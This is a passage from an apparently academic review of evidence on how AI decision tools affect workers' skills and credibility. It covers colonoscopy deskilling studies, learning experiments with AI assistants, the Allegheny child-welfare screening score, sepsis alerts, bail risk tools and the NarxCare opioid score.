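The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The examination date then determined whether the software was on, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these later colonoscopies without the software to those from the three months before it was introduced. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre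 after the introduction, to give staff time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

Across 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) before the software arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

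Chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop this large, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of other changes that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more often male, which raises it. Statistical adjustment can account for differences like these, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients, and there was no record of how long the endoscopists spent looking. A comparison group of endoscopists who never got the software would have shown whether detection was falling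 anyway.

The colonoscopies with AI add to the doubt. The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of these 734 procedures, which is no better than their unaided rate of 28% before the software was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the software should have raised these endoscopists' rate to about 36%. Perhaps they had become so much less vigilant that the software could not make up for it, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

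The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, 29.4% and 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues say this could be regression to the mean, in which a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually high one. That might explain why rates fell most at these two centres, but it explains the overall fall only if the combined rate for all four centres was unusually high that autumn.

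Even if the software was the cause, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They still did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice, and it seems unlikely that people with decades of experience forgot in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have paid less attention when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the endoscopists less motivated, less focused and less responsible. The study did not test whether detection recovered after a longer period without AI.

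Other doctors interpreted the findings in letters to the same journal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists with AI may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they had AI, and suspect that people start looking for the software's marks instead of polyps. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

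### A Japanese centre with no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*. They followed the endoscopists at a Japanese centre that put detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms, from January 2021 to December 2023. They used propensity-score matching to pair patients whose recorded characteristics gave them a similar chance of being examined with AI, which left 2,356 patients in each group. They also kept running totals of the endoscopists' successes and failures over time, in which a lasting change in performance changes the slope.

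Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived improved even in colonoscopies without it, while those with lower initial rates showed no significant change.

Matching makes the patients examined with and without AI more comparable, but the study still has no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The stronger endoscopists might have improved just as much over three years without the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the same journal, welcomes the result but points out that it comes from a single centre, that none of the endoscopists were beginners, and that the study team included developers of the software.

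The adenoma detection rate may also be a poor measure of the skill that matters most. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas in the group without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. One interpretation is that the software distracts people by marking trivial growths. But the study was not randomised, and patients more likely to have cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. In Poland, the average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was almost the same before and after endoscopists started working with AI, at 0.062 and 0.063, so the growths they missed may mainly have been less dangerous ones. Advanced adenomas were too rare for a small change to show, though.

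Sánchez, whose search ended in August 2026, found direct clinical evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. He grades it as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. He selected the sources by himself, and his discussion of lost skill omits the Japanese study, whose results further weaken the case for deskilling. The Polish study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is too weak to justify trusting any endoscopist less because she has worked with AI.

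### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Randomised experiments outside medicine give clearer evidence, though mostly about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the whole solution, and everyone could search the web. Afterwards, they all took a quiz on Trio without AI.

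The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, although 4.15 points out of 27 is about 15. The AI group finished the tasks only slightly sooner, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

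The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving these errors themselves. If so, people who used the assistant got less feedback on the skill they would most need to check its code.

The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and described six patterns.

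| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
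| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people who used the assistant to understand the library averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. People who typed out the generated code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that thinking about the code matters more than spending time on it. But people chose their own way of working, so the better scorers may already have been more curious or more able, and the highest average comes from two people.

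None of the programmers in this experiment knew Trio beforehand, so those who delegated the work failed to acquire a skill rather than losing one. This result covers only one hour, in which they had little reason to care about the library. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which need less human participation than a chat assistant, to leave people knowing even less, but they did not test this.

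### Fractions and reading after the assistant is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions. One group could ask an AI assistant for the answers until the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems unaided. The table shows the results on those three problems, with the effect size, in standard deviations, for problems solved.

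| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved without ever having AI | Effect size | Skipped after AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could meet this requirement by asking the AI for the answers. In the second experiment, everyone took a pretest without help. The effect on solving problems was less than half as large, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

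In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had the assistant. This fits the programmers' results, but again people chose how to use the AI. The 12% of the AI group who said they had not used it at all solved 89%. The people who never had the assistant didn't use AI either, so the difference between these two groups probably comes from who chose to ignore the assistant. The same kind of selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, although all the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

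Adults do not forget fractions in ten or fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, so they may have improved while those with AI did not. Some of those with AI may also have lost interest when it was removed, since there was no penalty for wrong answers, in pay or otherwise. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone later, so the experiments show worse performance just after the AI was removed but do not show whether the effect lasts.

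### When lost skill harms the worker

A nurse's loss of skill endangers patients if the AI system goes down during her shift. Imagining that the system never fails makes it easier to see how the loss harms the nurse herself.

Losing any skill makes a person at least slightly less able to know things, and the loss is greater when other things she needs to know depend on that skill. Someone who forgets how to do long division may hardly miss it. But a radiologist who can no longer read a scan unaided has less epistemic agency, even if every diagnosis is correct, because she can't tell whether she agrees with the software, give a patient reasons of her own, or learn much from an unusual case.

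She may also be unaware of the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who never work through a difficulty alone do not find out what they are capable of. Their experiments did not test this idea, but if it is right, a person who relies on AI may become less skilled and also lose track of how skilled she is. She would then have trouble deciding when her objections were worth raising.

Any harm to a trainee who never acquires the skill has to be measured against what she would otherwise have learned, because she did not have the skill before. She has a serious complaint if a hospital promised to train her and then had her spend that time approving a system's output. Experienced staff have a complaint if their employer makes them follow the system, lets their skills fade, and still holds them responsible for catching its mistakes.

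### Obsolete skills and ordinary progress

Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with calculators and autopilot. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn to other things, and that this is not inherently harmful.

In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Even if radiologists who work this way become slightly worse at reading scans unaided, the women they screen may still be much better off. It would be hard to justify missing those cancers to keep radiologists in practice.

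But a calculator is almost never wrong, and its user can check the answer with a rough estimate. A diagnostic system makes mistakes, and hospitals usually keep a doctor there partly to catch them. Doctors still need that skill as long as catching mistakes is part of their job. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that giving up a skill becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve what people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Someone who defends the loss of skill as progress should also be able to show what people did with the attention they saved. In Poland, the detection rate was no higher with AI than it had been before, though the study did not measure everything an endoscopist might do better.

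A skill can also become less useful while the person keeps it. Germenis argues that this is happening as medicine divides familiar diseases into molecular subtypes and risk groups that call for different treatments. A doctor may still recognise a disease but not know which treatment a particular patient needs. She deserves less trust in choosing the treatment than she did in identifying the disease. Germenis thinks institutions have to respond as well as individual doctors, which seems fair if the institutions introduced the new categories and still hold doctors responsible for the decision.

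### How lost skill makes an unfair ranking accurate

Suppose a nurse judges 80% of cases correctly and an AI system 75%, but her hospital believes the sales material and requires her to follow the system whenever they disagree. The hospital is wrong to rank the system above her. After she has followed it for some years, her unaided accuracy falls to 70%. The hospital's ranking is now correct, even though the system has not improved.

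Her objections also deserve less belief now. At the start, she was right in 200 of the 350 cases (57%) where she and the system disagreed. Now she is right in 175 of 400 (44%). A manager who always assumed the system was right used to be wrong about most of her objections and is now right about most of them, even though the manager's own judgment hasn't improved.

People could not see any of this from the hospital's error rate, which stays at 25% throughout because the rule always uses the system's answer. An auditor who first tests the nurse after her skill has declined will conclude that the rule was always justified. Measuring her credibility deficit could be just as misleading. If her managers have always thought her 60% reliable, her deficit has halved from 0.20 to 0.10, but only because she has become worse.

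The reliability objection, that ranking a better system above a person does her no injustice, now applies to this nurse. She can still complain about how the ranking became accurate, because the hospital underrated her and therefore adopted a rule that weakened the skill that would have proved the hospital wrong. This complaint does not entitle her to overrule the system today, since always following her would cause 50 more errors per 1,000 patients than always following the system. The hospital may owe her a chance to regain the skill, or at least release from responsibility for decisions she can no longer judge.

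The ten-point loss in this example is hypothetical. The Polish study found a smaller fall on a different measure. The cause of that fall is uncertain, and the study did not look at how colleagues treated the endoscopists' opinions. Rankings could also become outdated because skill improves. If working with AI helped the stronger endoscopists in Japan improve, a ranking that was accurate when the software was introduced would now underrate them. A hospital can find out whether its staff's unaided skill has fallen or risen only if it tested them without the system before introducing it. People who trained with the system from the start have no earlier score, so the hospital would need to compare them with people who trained without it.

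## Observations and interviews in workplaces that use AI advice

Whether people overrule an AI system depends on written rules about who may do so, but also on how much work an override takes and how managers react. To find out how people and AI systems share authority in practice, researchers have observed people at work, interviewed them and counted their overrides. The fullest evidence comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

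### Who can overrule the score in Allegheny County

When someone reports that a child may be suffering neglect, a call screener records the allegation, checks county records on the household and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses county records to estimate how likely a court is to order a child's removal from the home within two years, and converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The county must investigate every report that state law classes as abuse, so the score affects only other reports, which are mostly about neglect.

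Allegheny County DHS (2024), the human services department that runs the hotline, describes the score as one source of information among several and says that staff always keep their discretion. But the software sets a default for some reports. If the score is 18 or more and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the default is to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" notice appears and the default is to close the report. These thresholds have changed over time.

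Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that staff must get a supervisor's explicit approval and write down their reasons to close a high-risk report. They don't need that approval to investigate a low-risk one. It therefore takes more effort to spare a family an investigation than to start one. That is defensible if missing a child in danger is much worse than making an unnecessary visit, but families bear the burden of the unnecessary visits.

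The investigators who visit the family never see the score, so it doesn't influence their conclusions. Researchers can therefore use those conclusions as a partly independent check on the hotline's decisions.

### The period when some scores were wrong

For more than a year after the tool was introduced, a software fault made some database queries return zeros instead of the correct figures, so some of the scores screeners saw were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed, then compared staff decisions with both sets of scores, using 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

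The tool changed which families the county investigated. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, probably because there were only enough investigators for that many. But they investigated more of the reports with very high scores and fewer of those with low ones. They investigated 71% of reports whose corrected score warranted a high-risk label, up from 58% before the tool.

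Staff still used their own judgment. At that time, the high-risk label read "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close the report. Staff investigated only 66% of reports with this label. When the label was an error, they investigated 57%, even though nothing on the screen showed the error. The gap between correct and mistaken labels must be wider than nine points, because the 66% includes the mistaken ones.

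They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. The outcomes support these choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in this range.

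The results are less reassuring for families with inflated scores. Except at the top of the scale, staff investigated these families about as often as families who correctly received the same score. Many of the errors were small, and a cautious screener might investigate a doubtful report anyway. But the same pattern would also appear if inflated scores made staff suspicious of families.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff caught as many errors as they did partly because they had spoken to the callers and could look up the records that the fault had kept out of the score. The staff had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and it's an open question whether people who learned it with the score would do as well. When other researchers interviewed nine screeners several years later, four had never done the job without the tool.

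The corrected score comes from the same model and can be wrong about a particular child, so a decision that agrees with it can also be wrong. The cases that investigators opened are better evidence, but they exist only for families the hotline chose to investigate.

### What the screeners told interviewers

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) found that staff often felt they had less authority than the override figures suggest. Almost five years after the hotline adopted the tool, the researchers spent about 37 hours there observing and interviewing the nine screeners and four supervisors.

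Staff gave sensible reasons for disagreeing with scores. In one case, the score seemed high because the household's record included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, parents in custody disputes had reported each other so often that the number of reports raised the score. Staff also investigated one family with a low score because a relative who worried them was visiting, information the tool had no access to.

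Allegheny County DHS acknowledges in its summary of the interviews that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. To find out, some reran the tool with slightly different data, for example by leaving out a relative. They also placed informal bets on what the next score would be. One screener compared using the tool to religious faith.

Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. Monthly meetings covered how often they had overridden the high-risk default. Nobody had told them of a limit, but they believed they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they had therefore sent families for investigation against their own judgement. A supervisor said people did not want to be accused of not using the tool. Investigators sometimes complained about these weak cases, and supervisors found the decisions hard to explain to them because investigators never saw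 the score.

The interviews are strong evidence that staff felt pressure, but weak evidence of how the county would have treated staff who overrode often. They cover 13 people in one office, who may have been wrong to think that overrides were limited. Believing in a limit can still change decisions. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. But while they were watching, she saw a high score and switched from closing a report to investigating it. She said she had to, although the score was too low to trigger the high-risk default.

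Kawakami and colleagues' evidence about how the county handled objections bears more directly on whether it wronged staff as knowers. The box where staff explained overrides was partly meant to collect feedback on the tool. Some staff who commented got no reply, and others got an explanation of why the score had been right. Several gave up commenting. In their view, the county had asked experts for their reasons and then not taken those reasons seriously, which would be a fair complaint even if every disputed score had been correct.

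Allegheny County DHS says staff distrust the tool mostly because they don't know how it works, and points to research on biases in human judgement. Both points have some force. But the people who ran the tool deliberately told screeners little about it, because they feared that staff would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted. It would be unfair to limit what people know about a system and then discount their doubts as uninformed. The county did act on at least one suggestion from staff, adding the type of allegation to the model in 2018.

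People would still disagree about the tool's purpose even if everyone understood how it works. Screeners mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the score predicts removal over two years. One screener pointed out that only the county can have children removed, so an investigation itself makes removal more likely. Allegheny County DHS's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, presents the tool as still in use and describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Removal is a reasonable stand-in for harm, but the two can differ in the way the screener described.

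### What an override log leaves out

A count of overrides records only the disagreements that reach the final decision, even though it seems more objective than asking people how they feel. For example, a tool might flag 100 reports in each of two offices. In the first, staff disagree with 40 flags but raise only 30 objections, and their supervisors accept 25. In the second, staff disagree with 25 flags, and their supervisors accept every objection. Both offices record 25 overrides, but the first office's count leaves out 15 disagreements.

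Published figures differ on how often supervisors in Allegheny County overrode mandatory screen-ins. The county's Department of Human Services cites an early study that found about a quarter were overridden, while figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply about a third. Both figures show that supervisors could override the default, but they don't measure how much authority the screeners had, because supervisors made the final decision.

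Interviews can recover some of the missing objections, but they can't show whether the objections were right. As on a hospital ward, judging how much trust a screener deserved would require finding out who was right in each case, which is hard when nobody investigates. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) used new reports as a substitute. After the tool was introduced, the share of children whose reports the hotline had closed and who had no new report within 60 days may have fallen slightly, mainly among those aged four to six. But a family can be reported again without having neglected anyone, and a neglected child may not be reported again.

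The screeners also had little basis for judging their own reliability. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the tool arrived, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had assessed. An experienced screener might therefore have been very confident in her judgement without much evidence to support it.

### When less discretion may help families

The families' interests may conflict with those of the staff. Before the tool, the hotline was about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by about 3.3 points, mostly among reports with high scores, where the default is strongest. The racial gap in how often courts removed children within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found no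 significant change in disparities during the tool's first 17 months, but they had less data.

Two of the later study's three researchers helped develop the tool. Most of the analysis compares Black and white families before and after the tool was introduced, so any other change that affected the two groups differently could distort the results. For removals, the researchers also used abuse reports as a comparison group, because the county had to investigate those whatever the score, and they found a similar result. If the findings are right, a rule that made screeners feel less trusted may also have made the hotline treat Black families more fairly.

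Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the hotline's decisions with those the tool would have produced alone, and estimated that staff reduced the racial gap in investigations from 20% to 9%. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is theoretical, because the county never intended the tool to work without people. Both findings can be true, since the tool may have made staff more even-handed while staff corrected some of the tool's disparities. In that case, families would have reason to want both staff and the tool involved.

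Agencies may not need a strong default to get these benefits. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which child-protection workers saw a risk score, with no default attached, for some reports but not for others. According to *Better Together?* (2025), access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpreted the pattern of results as a sign that the score freed workers to concentrate on other important details of the allegations. A worker who uses a score in this way keeps her authority and arguably exercises more epistemic agency than she did without it. However, Larimer's child-protection system involves far fewer Black children than Allegheny's, so the trial provides little evidence about whether weak advice would have narrowed Allegheny's racial gap.

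People affected by these tools have objections that neither the staff nor the accuracy figures represent well. Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Participants worried that such tools extend surveillance of families, and they wanted affected families to have more say in their use. Allegheny County DHS replies that many of these concerns do not seem justified and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps. This reply addresses the worry about bias but not the request for more say. Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* describes another concern, that the tool could lead the county to discriminate against families with disabilities.

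### Sepsis alerts, nurses and doctors

In a hospital, a doctor may be free to override the same kind of alert that a nurse has to follow. Melissa Beebe needed a physician's approval to depart from the sepsis protocol, whereas the physician who overheard Adam Hart's argument ordered a different treatment. Some difference is unavoidable because doctors have the legal power to prescribe. But a nurse who has just examined a patient may know something that the doctor who could approve the override does not.

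In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins (2020) studied Sepsis Watch, a system that estimated the risk of sepsis for emergency department patients at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the estimates from elsewhere in the building, checked the records of high-risk patients and telephoned the emergency doctors, who decided what to do.

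These calls reversed the usual direction of authority, because a nurse who had not seen the patient was suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor who probably had. The nurses had to learn when to call and how to phrase the warning so that a busy doctor would listen. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that the system depended on it, though it is easy to overlook. The alert gave doctors a reason to listen to the nurses but gave the nurses no authority to act. The nurses also had to risk some of their own credibility on a computer-generated warning that they could not fully explain.

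Doctors' freedom to ignore advice also has drawbacks. Ammeling and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to give advice too little weight relative to their own opinion, and that those with longer tenure or a sense of greater power seek less advice. A senior doctor may therefore dismiss a good alert without having to explain why, while a nurse has to justify rejecting even a bad one. If so, hospitals demand reasons from the people least likely to be overconfident, though the research covered advice in general and did not compare doctors with nurses.

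Surveys suggest that nurses often disagree with software. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses in early 2024. Among those whose employers used algorithms to rate how much care patients needed, 69% said the ratings did not match their own assessments. The union campaigns against many uses of AI in nursing, which may have influenced who took part and how they answered. A mismatch also does not show whether the nurse or the software was right. The Black Book poll asked more directly about authority, and only a minority of nurses felt safe overriding AI. Neither survey asked doctors the same questions, so the results do not show how much worse the nurses' position is than the doctors'.

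Some clinicians who work with sepsis alerts describe them much more favourably. Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–Machine Teaming Is Key to AI Adoption*, interviewed clinicians who used TREWS, the alert that clinicians can confirm or dismiss. The clinicians saw themselves as partners of the system and did not think it replaced their judgement. Their trust grew with experience, and they valued the autonomy that the design left them. Some of the researchers had helped to develop TREWS, and clinicians who liked it may have been more likely to agree to an interview. The contrast with Beebe's experience still makes sense, because these clinicians could dismiss an alert that Beebe would have had to obey.

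Doctors with authority over an AI system may still be unable to use its advice well. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. In all three, the AI tools often disagreed with the radiologists without giving reasons, which left them less certain. Radiologists in only one department regularly used the tool's results in their decisions, after spending time working out how its claims related to their own. In the other two, radiologists kept full authority but mostly missed any benefit the advice might have brought.

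### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges have more formal authority than nurses or call screeners, and may need to give no more than a sentence of explanation to override a tool's advice. In Kentucky, a pretrial tool rates defendants as low, moderate or high risk. A 2011 law made release without money bail the default for the low- and moderate-risk groups, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason.

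Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined the results of the reform. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the racial gap in detention grew afterwards for two reasons. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the recommendations more often, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. Judges also overrode low and moderate ratings more often when the defendant was Black. The summary doesn't give the size of this second difference, so it doesn't show how much of the wider gap came from individual overrides and how much from differences between counties.

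A judge could reply that she knows things the score leaves out. She may have read the police report, heard about a threat to a witness, or learned that the defendant has nowhere to live. If such facts are more common among Black defendants than among other defendants with the same score, an unbiased judge would override Black defendants' ratings more often. This may still be unfair, especially if the fact left out of the score is poverty.

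One way to test the reply is to compare Black and white defendants whom judges only just decided to release. If judges apply the same standard to everyone, the two groups should miss court or face new charges about equally often. If the Black defendants do so less often, judges have probably been holding them to a stricter standard. The test is difficult because researchers have to work out which releases were close decisions, and they never learn how the detained defendants would have behaved.

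Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness, and seemed to make better use of information that it lacked. A court that banned overrides would prevent many mistakes but lose the knowledge of these more skilled judges. If it instead trusted all its judges equally, it would give most of them more credibility than their overrides justify.

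These measures also assume that judges are trying to predict the same thing as the algorithm. Stevenson and Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. A judge who knowingly does this is deciding what the defendant deserves, which the risk score doesn't measure, and has not misjudged the risk. Similarly, the screeners who cared more about a child's immediate safety than about removal within two years were not trying to predict the same thing as their algorithm.

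The decision subject's position here differs from that in most of the hospital cases. When an alert prevails over a nurse's judgement, she and her patient may both lose. But a judge who overrides a favourable score gains influence, while the defendant may lose his freedom. Protecting the judge's standing as a knower helps the defendant only if she also uses it to listen to him.

### What workers say about their standing

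Some workers are quicker to mention other concerns about AI than loss of standing. For *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 people in Australia in 2022 and 2023 about what most hindered the use of AI for diagnosing macular disease, a cause of sight loss. Of the 12 clinicians, five mentioned the cost and none mentioned a fear that AI would diminish their professional judgement. One of the ten healthcare leaders did raise that fear, and three worried about over-reliance. Because the interviewers asked about obstacles to adoption, a clinician who would have resented a mandatory alert had little reason to say so.

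People who already have to use a system talk more about their standing. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that child-welfare workers were frustrated by pressure to use algorithms to standardise decisions. Those who used the algorithms daily also stressed that they needed to be able to explain the models to one another and to policymakers. A worker who can't explain the basis of her own decision finds it hard to answer for it, and Malone and colleagues think that answering for one's decisions is part of what gives work its meaning. Similarly, an Allegheny screener wanted to see the main factors behind each score so that the tool would feel "collaborative versus telling me what to do".

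Other workers said the advice improved their position. All four Allegheny supervisors, and some of the screeners, found the score useful when they were unsure. A supervisor said a high score could give them the confidence to act on a doubtful report. One screener thought the score might correct for cultural prejudice, for example when a dirty house bothered her but did not endanger the child. Supervisors' decisions had often surprised another screener before the tool arrived, and she felt they had since become more consistent. If she was right, the tool may have made supervisors less likely to overrule screeners' recommendations arbitrarily.

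There is less evidence that the tool saved anyone tedious work. Before it was introduced, screeners were supposed to review records from many county systems but did not have time to make sense of them all, and the hotline now makes more than 80 decisions a day. A score that condenses these records should help, but Allegheny County DHS cites an estimate from Colorado that a similar tool cut the time spent on each report by only about 5%. Allegheny staff also found it tedious to write explanations for overrides, so the tool may have slowed down decisions that disagree with it while speeding up the rest.

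These feelings are also hard to weigh as evidence of harm. A screener who overestimated her own skill would feel insulted by an accurate score, and one who had lost her independence gradually might not feel anything. Staff at the hotline believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had grown used to it. An interviewer who met only the newest staff might find them content and still not know whether they had reason to complain.

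### Where workplaces differ from experiments

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) points out that most research on how people decide with AI is done in laboratories or on crowdsourcing platforms. It argues that to understand real decisions, researchers must watch people work under the pressures, deadlines and shortages of their organisations. The results at the hotline support this in at least two ways.

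Hotline screeners caught more wrong advice than experiments such as that of Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model misled clinicians, would suggest. Participants in such studies work from a fixed description of a case, and the AI system often has all the information they have. The screeners had a caller on the line and a database to search. They also knew that a mistake could leave a child in danger, while mistakes about the invented patients in experiments harm no one. The hotline study concerns one agency and mostly mild faults, so it doesn't show that experts in general are good at catching errors. But laboratory figures may exaggerate how much people defer to advice when they can check it against separate information.

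Experiments may also underestimate deference, because participants can usually reject advice without writing a report or worrying about a monthly meeting. Some hotline staff followed scores they distrusted, as Beebe did with her alert. A doctor who expects the kind of blame that mock jurors assign may do the same.

Participants in most experiments also decide alone. The hotline's official procedure assigned each report to one screener and one supervisor, but staff sat close together in an open office and discussed surprising scores. A screener who doubted a score of 19 could find out within a minute whether her colleagues shared her doubt, and tell her supervisor their views along with her own.

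## Documented cases of people disbelieved because of a computer's output

Hotline staff in Allegheny County who doubted a score could ask a colleague, but the parents named in the report were not present. Most of the evidence about people like these parents, whose word is weighed against a computer's output, comes from individual cases that journalists, courts or public inquiries have investigated. Two standard examples involve an opioid risk score in the United States and the accounting system of the British Post Office.

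### Kathryn's risk score

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs. NarxCare, developed by Appriss Health, analyses a patient's entries and gives doctors and pharmacists scores for her risk of drug misuse or overdose. Ideally, a high score prompts the doctor to talk to the patient.

In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz reported in Wired on a woman named Kathryn. Pozzi (2023) built an argument on her case in *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*. Kathryn had endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body and can cause severe pain. In July 2020 a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, citing "how high some risk scores are" in her chart. Pharmacies also turned her away. She knew she had never misused opioids, but saying so did not help. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio report that her record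 was later found to include her pet's medication, which had counted toward the score.

Nobody outside the company can say how much the pet's medication mattered, because Appriss did not fully disclose what goes into the score or how much each item counts. London (2021), in *Predicting Drug Diversion*, called the score a black box that had never had peer review or outside scrutiny. The legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, on whom Pozzi and Santoni de Sio rely, reports that a history of sexual assault, a criminal record and long journeys to a doctor or pharmacy can all affect a patient's score. Rural patients may have to travel far. A criminal record partly reflects how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood, so counting it disadvantages racial minorities.

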